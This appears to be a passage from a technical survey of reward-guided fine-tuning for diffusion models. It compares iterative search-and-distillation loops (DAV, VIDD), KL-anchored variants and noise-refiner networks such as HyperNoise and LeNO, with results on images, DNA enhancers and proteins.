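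DAV produces one finished path from every starting noise, whereas SMC can drop a starting noise altogether when its particles score badly. DAV should therefore preserve more of the variety that comes from the starting noise.

The training step maximises the likelihood of the stored paths:

$$\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t)$$

Training minimises the forward KL divergence from the search's paths to the model's. Because each denoising step is a Gaussian with fixed variance, this pulls the model's predicted mean towards the latent that the search picked. In the image experiments, the model received one gradient update after each round of search. A variant, DAV-KL, adds a penalty for moving away from the original model's denoising steps.

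### Results on images

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 40 simple animal prompts with the aesthetic score as the reward. They trained a rank-4 LoRA for 100 rounds, which took about 12 hours on eight consumer graphics cards, and averaged the results over three random seeds. They used ImageReward as a held-out measure. The comparison includes DDPO, the policy-gradient method from the previous section; DRaFT, which passes the reward's gradient back through the denoising steps; and DAS, an SMC search that leaves the model unchanged.

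| Method | Search for each new image? | Aesthetic score | Diversity (LPIPS distance) | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | no | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO | no | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| DRaFT | no | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAV | no | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV-KL | no | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| DAS | yes | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |
| DAV plus search | yes | 9.18 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| DAV-KL plus search | yes | 8.66 | 0.58 | 1.14 |

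DAV raised the aesthetic score by 2.64 points and left ImageReward about the same. Even without search, the DAV model had a higher aesthetic score than the original model with DAS search. Adding search to the DAV model raised the score by another 1.14 points without further reducing diversity.

But DAV's diversity score fell from the base model's 0.65 to 0.53, while DAS's stayed at 0.65. The score in the table averages over all pairs of images, including images of different animals, so it is a poor measure of diversity within a single prompt. Lee and colleagues measured same-prompt diversity separately, and their training curves show that DAV and DAV-KL preserved it better than the other fine-tuning methods.

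The comparison with DDPO and DRaFT is less secure than the one with the base model. Lee and colleagues report results for both methods from the last checkpoint before they judged that the model had collapsed. The standard deviation of ImageReward across seeds was 1.01 for DDPO and 0.64 for DRaFT, in each case larger than the average. DAV also used the reward's gradient here, which DDPO does not use. The test is narrow, because its 40 prompts are about animals and don't specify how many objects to show or where to place them.

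### Which parts of the loop matter

Two ablations tested the search step. The first trained the model on search results as usual but always ran the search on the original model. The second replaced the search with ordinary samples weighted by their exponentiated reward. Lee and colleagues report that neither version raised the aesthetic score.

The first result is surprising because a model trained on search results from the original model should at least approach the reward of those results, as it did in the single-round experiments by Anil and colleagues. One difference is that they trained for ten epochs on a fixed dataset, whereas DAV makes one small update per round. The ablation supports refreshing the search, but it doesn't show that a single round can't work.

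The second result may have a simpler explanation. At $\alpha = 0.005$, an image that scores 0.1 points higher than another gets nearly 500 million times the weight. If the ablation used the same $\alpha$, essentially one image determined each update. The reweighted version also did not use the reward's gradient, so the comparison changes two things at once.

The gradient probably produced much of the improvement in the main experiment, because the number of candidates per step had little effect on the results, and using many candidates lowered ImageReward. DAV can also run without a gradient. For two rewards based on how well an image compresses, Lee and colleagues dropped the gradient shift and increased the candidates from 4 to 16, and DAV-KL optimised both rewards within six rounds.

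Other settings mostly controlled how strongly the loop optimized the reward. Lowering $\alpha$ raised the aesthetic score, but very low values hurt prompt agreement and diversity. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.95, which gives early steps more weight, caused similar damage. Using more than one gradient update per round increased the reward, but using many reduced prompt agreement and diversity.

### DNA with a separate evaluator

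The DNA experiment is a better test of whether the loop improves anything besides its own reward. The task is to design 200-letter enhancers, which are stretches of DNA that increase gene activity. The generator is a masked diffusion model, which starts from a fully hidden sequence and reveals letters step by step instead of removing Gaussian noise.

Lee and colleagues trained two networks to predict enhancer activity, each on a separate part of a laboratory dataset. One supplied the reward, and the other only evaluated the finished model. An independent classifier also predicted whether the DNA would be accessible in the cell, as active enhancers must be. DRAKES, shown in the table, passes the reward's gradient back through the sampler, as DRaFT does.

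| Method | Predicted activity | Share predicted accessible | Diversity (average edits between sequences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.13 | 0.018 | 111.6 |
| DRAKES | 6.05 | 0.784 | 90.4 |
| DDPO | 7.51 | 0.129 | 49.1 |
| DAV | 7.71 | 0.552 | 87.9 |
| DAV plus search | 9.24 | 0.920 | 87.1 |

These figures are averages over six seeds. DDPO and DAV reached similar activity, but DAV's sequences were far more varied and passed the accessibility test more often. DRAKES did better on accessibility but had lower activity. Searching with the tuned model improved both activity and accessibility. The paper's text gives slightly lower figures for the last row, 9.04 and 0.865, which would not change the ranking.

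The second activity network has the same architecture as the reward network and was trained on the same kind of data, so it may share the reward network's mistakes. The accessibility classifier is a more independent check, and it separates the methods much more clearly than the activity score does.

### VIDD: weighting steps instead of selecting them

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Distillation for Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models in Biomolecular Design*, built a loop called VIDD for rewards without gradients, such as the output of docking software. It trains on weighted steps and needs no search among several candidates. Besides the student, the program keeps a slower copy of it, which it refreshes every $K$ training steps. Each update has three parts:

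1. Roll-in: produce partly denoised samples $x_t$, using the original model for some paths and the slower copy for the rest. Training can use samples from any model, so the method is off-policy.
2. Roll-out: from each $x_t$, take one denoising step with the slower copy to get $\bar x_{t-1}$, and score the clean-sample estimates before and after it.
3. Distillation: train the student to make the same step, multiplying its log-likelihood by a weight.

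The weight is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r(\hat x_0(\bar x_{t-1})) - r(\hat x_0(x_t))}{\alpha}\right)$$

A step gets a weight above 1 if it raises the estimated reward and below 1 if it lowers it. The student therefore learns a version of the slower copy tilted toward higher estimated reward, and each refresh moves the target further in that direction.

Su and colleagues tested VIDD on proteins, DNA and small molecules. One protein reward was the share of the chain that folds into flat structures called β-sheets. The other was how confidently AlphaFold, a structure-prediction system, predicted that a designed protein binds to a given target (PD-L1 or IFNAR2). The table gives medians, and higher values are better. "Weighted fine-tuning" trains only on reward-weighted samples from the original model.

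| Reward | Base model | Best-of-n search | Weighted fine-tuning | DDPO | VIDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-sheet share | 0.05 | 0.26 (n = 32) | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Binding to PD-L1 | 0.15 | 0.27 (n = 128) | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Binding to IFNAR2 | 0.12 | 0.25 (n = 128) | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| DNA activity | 0.14 | 1.30 (n = 32) | 1.17 | 7.38 | 8.28 |
| Molecule docking score | 7.2 | 10.2 (n = 32) | 7.8 | 8.5 | 9.4 |

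On four of the five tasks, VIDD far outperformed best-of-n search on the original model. Repetition should help most on these tasks, because the base model almost never produces good outputs for them. Weighted fine-tuning did much worse than VIDD, although it also differs in weighting whole samples instead of steps. On the fifth task, docking, best-of-32 search on the original model beat VIDD, and best-of-32 search on the VIDD model reached 12.1.

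VIDD's forward-KL training did not reliably preserve diversity. Su and colleagues measured protein diversity, for which the base models scored about 0.9. VIDD fell to 0.52 for both β-sheets and IFNAR2. DDPO also fell to 0.52 for β-sheets, but only to 0.72 for IFNAR2, where it gained much less reward than VIDD. Using the original model for some of the roll-in paths increased diversity on PD-L1.

The DNA result depends heavily on the refresh interval. Refreshing every 5 steps ($K = 5$) gave an activity of 8.28 and an accessible share of 0.82, compared with 7.06 and zero when refreshing after every step, and 7.76 and 0.05 when refreshing every 10 steps. For $K = 20$, the accessibility figure and a measure of sequence composition are identical to those reported for DDPO, so they may be a copying error. Because the method worked well at only one of the tested intervals, the result may be partly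 due to chance. When Lee and colleagues ran VIDD as a baseline, it scored 7.31 for activity and 0.55 for accessible share.

### Tilting the current model or staying tied to the original

In plain DAV and in VIDD, each round tilts the current model. If training copies the tilted distribution perfectly, $k$ rounds produce a distribution proportional to $p(x)\exp(k\,r(x)/\alpha)$, the same as one round at $\alpha/k$. The number of rounds therefore controls the final strength of the tilt as much as $\alpha$ does, and further rounds keep strengthening it until only the highest-scoring outputs remain. This is true even though VIDD uses the original model for roll-in, because roll-in affects which samples the student trains on but not the target at each of them.

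A penalty for distance from the original model gives the loop a destination. Suppose that each round maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_q[r(x)] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_k) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

where $p_k$ is the current model and $p$ the original. If $p_k$ is proportional to $p\exp(c_k r)$, the solution has the same form with

$$c_{k+1} = \frac{\alpha c_k + 1}{\alpha + \beta}$$

This sequence converges to $c = 1/\beta$, which gives the tilted distribution of the first section with $\beta$ in place of $\alpha$. The penalty towards the current model now affects only how fast the sequence converges. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the first five rounds give tilts of 0.83, 1.53, 2.11, 2.59 and 2.99, approaching a limit of 5. Without the anchor, the tilt would reach 5 in the fifth round and keep growing.

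*Faster WIND* (2024) derives a similar result for repeated best-of-n training of language models. Each round adds a multiple of the logarithm of an output's win rate against the current model. The total weight of these terms grows with every round unless there is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which shrinks the contributions of earlier rounds geometrically and keeps the total bounded.

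DAV-KL approximately follows the same idea. On images, its anchor reduced the aesthetic score from 8.04 to 6.99 while raising diversity and ImageReward. Part of that difference may reflect slower progress, because both versions ran for 100 rounds. Comparing them at equal reward would be more informative.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, show that penalising distance from the original model isn't enough on its own. Their method, SQDF, applies this penalty throughout and updates the model with reward gradients instead of copying search results. They compared it with SEIKO, which has a similar penalty but passes gradients through the whole denoising path. The program could query the aesthetic score only a limited number of times, so the reward was a learned stand-in for it. Both methods reached aesthetic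 scores between 7.5 and 7.9, but ImageReward was 1.10 to 1.14 for the versions of SQDF and −1.08 to −1.69 for those of SEIKO.

### Correcting for earlier rounds

Iterative importance fine-tuning keeps the original target in a different way. Denker, Padhy and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Importance Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*, calculate how much more often the current model produces each sample than the original did, and correct for it. A sample gets the weight

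$$w(x_0) = \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x_0)}{\alpha}\right)\prod_t \frac{p(x_{t-1}|x_t)}{p_k(x_{t-1}|x_t)}$$

The product compares the probability of each step on the path under the two models. The program already computes most of the values this requires while sampling. If earlier rounds made one kind of image ten times as common, its weight falls by a factor of ten. Once the current model matches the tilted distribution, all samples have equal weight and further rounds change nothing.

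The program accepts each sample with probability $\min(1, w/c)$ and trains on the accepted ones with the ordinary denoising loss. It chooses $c$ to accept a set share of samples, between 10% and 60%. Denker and colleagues prove that each round lowers the free energy (the path divergence from the original model minus $r/\alpha$), assuming the model fits the accepted samples perfectly.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 was fine-tuned separately for each of three prompts, with ImageReward as the reward. For "A green colored rabbit", the reward rose from −0.21 to 1.46, slightly above the 1.33 of best-of-6 search. For the other two prompts, the reward was close to that of best-of-6, below it on one and above it on the other. But diversity among images for the rabbit prompt fell from 0.154 to 0.051, and diversity on all three prompts was lower than with DPOK, a reinforcement-learning method with a KL penalty.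 An anchored target distribution can still be narrow if it is tilted strongly toward high reward, and imperfect training can narrow the model's outputs further.

Pachebat, Conforti and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning*, tilt the current model in each round but fix the total in advance. They split one tilt into $N$ equal parts, each of strength $1/(N\alpha)$. For a small part, the change in score is approximately

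$$\frac{1}{N\alpha}\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\nabla_{x_t}\log q(x_t|x_0),\; r(x_0)\big)$$

where $q(x_t|x_0)$ is the distribution of noisy samples made from $x_0$, and the covariance runs over the clean samples that could have produced $x_t$. The program can estimate this from samples and their rewards, without a reward gradient. After $N$ rounds it stops.

The only test used points in a plane, with two clusters that the reward should shift upwards by 2. Going from 20 to 200 parts raised the total running time from about one minute to 11 and did not consistently improve accuracy. Pachebat and colleagues report a negative log-likelihood of 3.28 for the base model and between 6.3 and 7.2 after tilting. The target is only a shifted copy of the base distribution, so a perfect model would score about 2.8 on either. These scores suggest that the method does not recover the target, contrary to their conclusion.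 The idea of a fixed total is sound, but this experiment gives little reason to expect it to work on images.

### Choosing the settings

The choice of search method depends mainly on the reward. If the reward is differentiable and fast to compute, a DAV-style search can use its gradient at every step. If the reward works only on finished samples, as with a human rating or a physical simulation, best-of-n is safer because clean-image estimates may be too blurry to score reliably. VIDD doesn't need a gradient, but it does need to score these estimates.

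Small values of $n$ need the fewest samples. Five rounds of best-of-4 reach the equivalent of best-of-1,024 with 20 candidates per training image. Ten rounds of best-of-2 also take 20, and two rounds of best-of-32 take 64. But each extra round adds a training run and another set of copying errors, so best-of-4 is a better starting point than best-of-2.

The anchor's strength should depend on how far the model can acceptably move from the original. A practical way to choose it is to run a few rounds at two or three strengths and compare the models at equal reward. If a stronger anchor gives better held-out scores, it is worth the extra rounds. If it only takes longer to reach the same scores, stopping earlier with a weaker anchor would work as well.

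Developers must also choose whether each round continues from the current weights or restarts from the original ones. DAV, VIDD and iterative tilting continue from the current weights. This takes less compute per round because the model needs only a small update, but training errors can build up in the weights. Restarting trains the original model on the newest samples, which removes errors that don't appear in those samples. It doesn't bring back images that disappeared from the samples in earlier rounds, and each round needs a longer training run. Restarting is most practical with a LoRA and a few large rounds, and would make little sense with DAV's 100 small rounds.

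Mixing in samples from earlier rounds slows the loop down but keeps some of the earlier variety. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) uses expert iteration on diffusion models that choose actions instead of making images. Each round runs a best-of-100 search on 1,000 new problems, then trains for 10,000 steps. Data from $j$ rounds earlier is weighted by $0.8^j$, so after many rounds the newest data has only a fifth of the total weight. In SQDF, removing the store of past samples raised the aesthetic score from 7.87 to 8.06 and slightly reduced diversity.

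### When to stop

The reward alone can't show when to stop, because it usually keeps rising after the images have begun to deteriorate. Developers should save a checkpoint after every round and compare its samples with and without search on a fixed set of held-out prompts. The samples without search show what the model has learned. Samples with search can keep improving even if the model itself does not, and the action-model experiments above evaluated only the model combined with search during the loop.

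If search still finds much better samples but the model's own samples have stopped improving, the problem is in training. More updates per round or a larger adapter may help, but a stronger search would not. If search barely improves on the model's own samples, the model has little left to learn from this search, and further rounds would mostly add divergence.

If a held-out score falls for two consecutive rounds, the developer has reason to return to the last checkpoint before the fall. The same applies if images generated from the same prompt become clearly less diverse, since repeated selection can remove whole kinds of image that later rounds no longer sample. Anchored methods allow another test because they have a fixed objective, the average reward minus the penalty for distance from the original model. Once that objective stops rising, any further gain in reward requires more divergence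 than the developer had decided to accept.

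## Training a network to choose better starting noise

The loops in the last section keep changing the generator's weights, so training errors can build up in them. A noise refiner avoids this by leaving the generator frozen. It learns to do in a single pass what ReNO, the noise optimiser of Eyring and colleagues, does with up to 50 gradient steps per image.

The main example is HyperNoise, the method of *Noise Hypernetworks*, which comes partly from the same researchers as ReNO.

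### Tilting the noise instead of the image

Let $G$ be a generator that uses no randomness after the start, so that for a given prompt the noise $z$ determines the image $G(z)$. The noise normally follows a standard Gaussian with density $\pi(z)$. Tilting that density by the reward of the resulting image gives

$$\pi^*(z) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi(z)\exp\big(r(G(z))/\alpha\big)$$

The exponential depends on $z$ only through the image, so all noises that produce the same image get the same factor, and the image's total probability changes by that factor too. Feeding noise from $\pi^*$ into the frozen generator therefore produces images from $p^*$, the tilted distribution of the first section. *Noise Hypernetworks* also proves that, of all noise distributions that produce $p^*$, $\pi^*$ has the smallest KL divergence from the Gaussian.

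A learned noise distribution $q$ can approach $\pi^*$ by minimising

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi) - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_q[r(G(z))]$$

This is the usual trade-off between reward and divergence, applied to noise instead of images. It avoids the intractable image probabilities that a KL penalty on images requires, because the density of Gaussian noise has a simple formula. Using noise matters most for one-step generators, which have no random denoising steps to penalise instead.

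### The HyperNoise loss

The refiner $f$ takes the noise and the prompt and outputs a change, so the generator starts from $\hat z = z + f(z, c)$. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of $f$ with respect to $z$. The change-of-variables formula gives the density of the refined noise, and comparing it with the Gaussian density gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[z\cdot f + \tfrac12\|f\|^2 - \log|\det(I+J)|\big]$$

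For Gaussian noise, the average of $z\cdot f$ equals the average of $\mathrm{tr}\,J$, an identity known as Stein's lemma. The divergence is therefore the average of $\tfrac12\|f\|^2$ plus the average of $\mathrm{tr}\,J - \log|\det(I+J)|$. HyperNoise drops the second part and sets $\alpha = 1$, which leaves a simple loss:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac12\|f(z,c)\|^2 - r(G(z + f(z,c)))\big]$$

The approximation needs a Lipschitz condition on the refiner. The changes the refiner makes to any two noises must differ by at most $\ell$ times the distance between those noises, with $\ell < 1$. The error is then at most $d(-\log(1-\ell) - \ell)$, or about $d\ell^2/2$ for small $\ell$, where $d$ is the number of values in the noise.

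SD-Turbo's noise has 16,384 values for a 512 by 512 image, so the bound on the error is 0.8 nats at $\ell = 0.01$ but 88 nats at $\ell = 0.1$. The bound guarantees a small error only if the refiner is very smooth. Training relies on the refiner starting at zero and on the penalty to keep the changes small, and does not enforce even $\ell < 1$.

The dropped terms matter most when the refiner pushes different noises together. Suppose it shrinks one coordinate of the noise to 1% of its original value. The squared-size penalty is then 0.49, while the true divergence is 4.1. If it set the coordinate to zero, the penalty would be 0.5 and the divergence infinite. The penalty measures how far each noise moves, but not whether many noises end up in nearly the same place, which would reduce variety.

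The divergence between noise distributions also limits how far the images can drift. By the data-processing inequality, passing two distributions through the same function cannot make them easier to tell apart, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{refined images}\,\|\,\text{base images}) \le \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$$

This inequality holds for any generator, but it applies to the true divergence, so a small penalty guarantees little drift only if the approximation is also accurate.

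### Training with a zero-initialised adapter

The refiner is the generator's own network with a LoRA added. It reuses what the generator has learned about text, and the program keeps only one copy of the network in memory. Early refiners without this design had trouble learning to respond to prompts from limited data.

The final layer outputs only the LoRA's contribution, without the frozen weights. One of the two LoRA matrices starts at zero, so the refiner's output is zero as well and the first training images are the generator's ordinary ones. Each update then has four steps:

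1. Draw a noise sample and a prompt.
2. Run the network with the LoRA on to get the change $f(z,c)$.
3. Add the change to the noise and run the network with the LoRA off to generate an image.
4. Score the image and pass the gradient of the loss back through the reward model and the generator to the LoRA.

The reward has to be differentiable, but the method needs no real images or examples of good noise. The main experiments trained on about 70,000 prompts for about 25 epochs, using six H100 graphics cards. The reward was ReNO's weighted sum of ImageReward, HPSv2.1, CLIPScore and PickScore, which is another network trained on human preferences.

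That amounts to about 1.75 million training images. Each takes two forward-backward passes through the network, one as refiner and one as generator, whereas ReNO takes 50 per image. Ignoring the reward models, training uses about as much compute as running ReNO on 70,000 images.

### A test with a deliberately bad reward

The redness experiment used a reward that has little to do with quality, an image's red channel minus the average of its green and blue channels. *Noise Hypernetworks* trained a refiner for SANA-Sprint, a few-step text-to-image model, and also tuned the generator directly with a LoRA of the same rank. Both were trained on 30 prompts. The evaluation used four other prompts, for photos of a parrot, a dolphin, a train and a car, and used ImageReward to check whether the images still matched their prompts.

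Direct tuning and the refiner both made the images redder. Under direct tuning, ImageReward fell as redness rose, and the pictures gradually stopped looking like images. With the refiner, ImageReward did not drop much. Direct tuning also needed a learning rate ten times lower, because at the refiner's rate it collapsed to pure red images within a few steps.

### HyperNoise compared with search

On GenEval, whose prompts do not appear in the training set, *Noise Hypernetworks* compared the refiner with ReNO and with best-of-50 search under the same combined reward:

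| Generator | Method | GenEval | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo (1 step) | base model | 0.49 | 0.2 |
| | HyperNoise | 0.57 | 0.3 |
| | best of 50 | 0.60 | 10 |
| | ReNO | 0.63 | 20 |
| SANA-Sprint (1 step) | base model | 0.70 | 0.2 |
| | HyperNoise | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| | best of 50 | 0.79 | 15 |
| | ReNO | 0.81 | 30 |
| FLUX-schnell (4 steps) | base model | 0.68 | 0.7 |
| | HyperNoise | 0.72 | 0.9 |
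| | ReNO | 0.76 | 40 |

HyperNoise gets about half of ReNO's improvement on each generator in a small fraction of a second. It also scores about as well as a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt. That search reached 0.59 on SD-Turbo and 0.75 on SANA-Sprint but took 95 seconds per image.

The gains on SANA-Sprint came mainly from prompts that involve several objects. Scores rose from 0.80 to 0.88 for drawing two objects, from 0.64 to 0.71 for counting and from 0.41 to 0.51 for position, while colour accuracy stayed about the same. On DPG-Bench's long prompts, the one-step score rose only from 77.6 to 79.2. The reward models process fewer than 77 tokens of a prompt, which is one reason to expect less improvement on long prompts.

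The images became slightly less varied. Across 50 images for each of GenEval's 553 prompts, the average DINO similarity between images from the same prompt rose from 0.780 to 0.825. LPIPS moved from 0.608 to 0.592, which also indicates a small loss of variety if those figures are distances.

### Comparison with tuning the generator directly

*Noise Hypernetworks* compared HyperNoise with direct LoRA tuning, using the same four rewards. It trained both on one-step generation, then tested them with more steps. The table gives GenEval scores for SANA-Sprint. HyperNoise needs one more network evaluation than the number of steps shown.

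| Steps | Base model | Direct LoRA tuning | HyperNoise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 0.74 | not reported | 0.76 |
| 32 | 0.71 | not reported | 0.72 |

Using a second evaluation for the refiner helped more than using it for a second step. With two evaluations, HyperNoise scored 0.75 and the base model scored 0.72. Direct tuning made the model worse, and more so as the number of steps increased. One plausible reason is that the tuned weights act at every step, so their errors compound, whereas the refiner acts only once. The directly tuned model also produced obvious artefacts that raised its reward.

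However, this experiment does not isolate the effect of freezing the generator, because the direct version appears to have had no penalty for moving away from the base model, while HyperNoise did. The direct version also used a learning rate of 0.001, at which direct tuning had collapsed in the redness experiment. A lower rate might have given a much better result.

The paper suggests that direct tuning overfits the reward. Having too many trainable parameters does not seem to be the cause, because reducing the LoRA rank from 64 to 8 lowered direct tuning's one-step score from 0.68 to 0.59. HyperNoise scored 0.75 at ranks 64 and 128 but 0.70 at rank 8, no better than the base model. DAV, from the last section, trained a 50-step model directly and raised its reward without lowering ImageReward, so the case for a frozen generator is strongest for few-step models.

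### Earlier refiners that learned from examples

Two projects from late 2024 trained refiners to imitate examples instead of maximising a reward. For *Golden Noise for Diffusion Models*, Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2024) collected pairs of ordinary and improved noise. To make the improved noise, they denoised a starting noise by one step with strong guidance, then reversed that step with weaker guidance. The difference in guidance strength left some information about the prompt in the resulting noise. They then generated an image from each noise and kept the pair only if HPSv2 scored the image from the improved noise higher by a set margin.

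The network learns to predict the improved noise from the original by minimizing squared error. It splits the original noise into singular vectors and singular values. It keeps the vectors, which barely differ between the original and improved noise, and predicts new values. A second branch adds a correction based on the prompt.

The gains were small. Training on 100,000 pairs for SDXL raised ImageReward on the Pick-a-Pic prompts from 0.58 to 0.65 and HPSv2 from 28.48 to 28.68. The new images scored higher than the originals on another preference model 52% of the time. Applying the one-step trick directly gave an ImageReward of 0.63, so the refiner did slightly better than the procedure that produced its training data. The filter probably explains this, because without it the refiner also scored 0.63. The refiner added about 3% to the time per image.

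Zhou, Shao and colleagues report that the refiner also works on other models, in one case after fine-tuning on only 600 pairs. In *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, Kim, Kim and Ye (2026) later applied the SDXL refiner to SDXL-Turbo without retraining, but ImageReward rose only from 0.761 to 0.762. This fits Kim and Lee's finding that noises that suit one model are nearly arbitrary choices for another.

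The other project, *A Noise is Worth Diffusion Guidance* (2024), used a refiner to replace classifier-free guidance. Ahn, Kang and colleagues generated images with guidance, then ran the sampler backwards without it to get starting noises that reproduce those images unguided. These noises differed only slightly from the originals, mostly in the low frequencies, which form broad patches rather than fine grain.

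The refiner starts from an ordinary noise, and the frozen model turns the refined noise into an image without guidance. The loss is the squared difference between this image and the one the model makes from the original noise with guidance. Training does not use noises recovered by running a sampler backwards, because that process introduces errors.

Gradients would normally have to pass through the network at every denoising step. Ahn and colleagues avoid this by treating the network's noise predictions as constants. Each step of the sampler is then

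$$x_{t-1} = a_t x_t + b_t \hat\epsilon$$

with $\hat\epsilon$ fixed, so the final image is a multiple of the starting noise plus a constant. The gradient that reaches the refined noise is just the difference between the two images, multiplied by a number. In their test, this converged faster than the full gradient and produced sharper images.

The refiner was trained on 50,000 prompt-image pairs. Reported quality is comparable to that of guidance at about twice the speed, because sampling no longer needs a second model evaluation at each step. Guidance distillation saves the same evaluations by changing the model or adding an adapter that runs at every step, while the refiner runs once and leaves the model unchanged. But the refiner doesn't take a guidance scale as input, so users cannot adjust guidance strength for each image.

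Some related methods avoid training a refiner. *Noise-Level Diffusion Guidance* (Mannering, Huang and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) adjusts the starting noise to align it better with the guidance signal, without extra networks, training data or backpropagation. *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026) instead trains a network to predict an image's preference score from the prompt and the noise, so a search can reject poor noise samples before generating their images.

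### Correcting the noise without a reward

Inverse noise correction repairs a model's errors using only real images. Anil and colleagues developed it for flow models, whose deterministic sampling path can be run backwards. A perfect model run backwards on real images would return Gaussian noise, but a trained model returns a slightly different distribution because of its training errors and finite steps. If sampling started from that distribution, the same model would reproduce the distribution of real images exactly.

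The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the trained model backwards on every image in the dataset and store the resulting noises.
2. Train a second, smaller flow model to turn Gaussian noise into noises like these.
3. To generate an image, run the small model first, then the original model from its output.

The backward run must undo each forward step exactly. To do this, Anil and colleagues solve an implicit equation at each step, and they prove that it has a unique solution if the step size times the model's Lipschitz constant is below 1. The mapping between noise and image is then invertible, so it preserves KL divergence. The error the second model must correct, measured as the KL divergence from the Gaussian to the recovered noises, therefore equals the first model's error, measured as the KL divergence from its images to the real ones.

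They tested this on flow models that they trained from scratch, with 65 million parameters for the original and 16 million for the corrector:

| Corrector steps | Original model steps | FID, faces (CelebA-HQ) | FID, churches (LSUN) | Compute per image (trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 11.93 | 8.40 | 6.9 |
| none | 200 | 13.39 | 8.63 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 8.94 | 7.90 | 0.9 |
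| 200 | 200 | 8.02 | 7.26 | 1.8 |

Running each model for 100 steps gave better results than running the original for 1,000, with about an eighth of the compute. The models are small and take no prompts. The corrector also adds parameters and training, so a fair control would give the original model the same extra amounts of both. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (Bojan, Sellam and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea partway through sampling, moving samples toward the distribution that the reversed path gives at that time. It reports better images on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, with little extra computation.

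### Refiners for rewards without gradients

HyperNoise needs the reward's gradient, so it cannot use a reward such as a laboratory simulation or a file-size measurement. Two methods from late 2026 remove that requirement. One is LeNO, from Kim and colleagues. Its refiner predicts an average change $m(z,c)$, adds fresh Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$, and rescales the result to the length of the original noise. During training, the program tries several changes from the same starting noise, compares their rewards, and makes the changes that scored above the group's average more likely.

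The added noise also gives a stricter bound than the one for HyperNoise. If $m$ were zero, adding the random part and restoring the length would leave the noise exactly Gaussian. Comparing this case with the trained refiner gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi) \le \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|m(z,c)\|^2$$

This is a true upper bound and needs no Lipschitz condition, but it penalizes changes more heavily. At $\sigma = 0.2$, about the best value tested, a change of a given size counts 25 times as much as in the HyperNoise formula. The training objective has its own coefficient on this term, so the actual penalty can be weaker.

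Kim and colleagues trained a separate refiner on SDXL-Turbo for each of three rewards. Each column of the table gives the reward that the refiner or the search optimised.

| Method | Network evaluations | Aesthetic score | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 5.34 | 21.93 | 0.76 |
| HyperNoise | 2 | 5.38 | 21.95 | 0.94 |
| LeNO | 2 | 5.46 | 22.72 | 1.02 |
| Best-of-n search | 800 | 5.71 | 22.99 | 1.20 |
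| LeNO with best of 50 | 100 | 5.95 | 23.19 | 1.44 |

Refining and searching work well together, since 50 refined candidates beat a search with eight times the compute. LeNO's lead over HyperNoise is less certain. HyperNoise barely changed PickScore even though it could use the gradient, so its settings may have been poor for this model. With the combined reward on SANA-Sprint, HyperNoise raised GenEval from 0.67 to 0.71 and LeNO raised it to 0.70.

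A version of LeNO that received the prompt but not the starting noise soon stopped improving. The best change depends on the starting noise, so a refiner that makes the same change to every noise sample for a given prompt can only follow an average direction.

LeNO is most useful when the reward is slow to compute. Kim and colleagues tested it on one-step protein generators, scoring each structure by designing amino-acid sequences for it and predicting how those sequences would fold. On one generator, LeNO raised the share of structures that some sequence was predicted to fold into from 0.15 to 0.31. A search using 480 scorings per protein reached 0.28. Training LeNO took about 36,000 scorings, as many as that search needs for 75 proteins.

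*Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (Shin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses a small flow model as the refiner, so it can reshape the noise distribution in several steps instead of one. On SD-Turbo, the refiner raised the aesthetic score from 6.09 to 6.46 at 0.15 seconds per image. Best-of-32 reached 6.57 and ReNO 6.52, but each took about 2.5 seconds per image.

Their results also support leaving the generator frozen. With one-step generation, two methods that tuned the generator directly gained little or no reward. With four steps on SANA-Sprint, one of them raised the reward, but ImageReward and diversity fell substantially, much more than with the refiner. These methods work without reward gradients, so the test differs from the one in *Noise Hypernetworks*, but both support freezing the generator.

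### What a frozen generator cannot produce

A refiner can only reach images that the frozen generator already makes from some noise. Shin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and point out that it applies to every method that targets the tilted distribution, because an image with zero probability still has zero probability after tilting.

SD-Turbo places objects correctly 7% of the time on GenEval's position prompts. HyperNoise raises this to 14%, while ReNO, with 50 gradient steps per image, raises it only to 11%. On SANA-Sprint, which starts at 41%, ReNO reaches 60% with the same rewards. The rewards can evidently favour correct positions, so the generator itself probably limits the gains on SD-Turbo.

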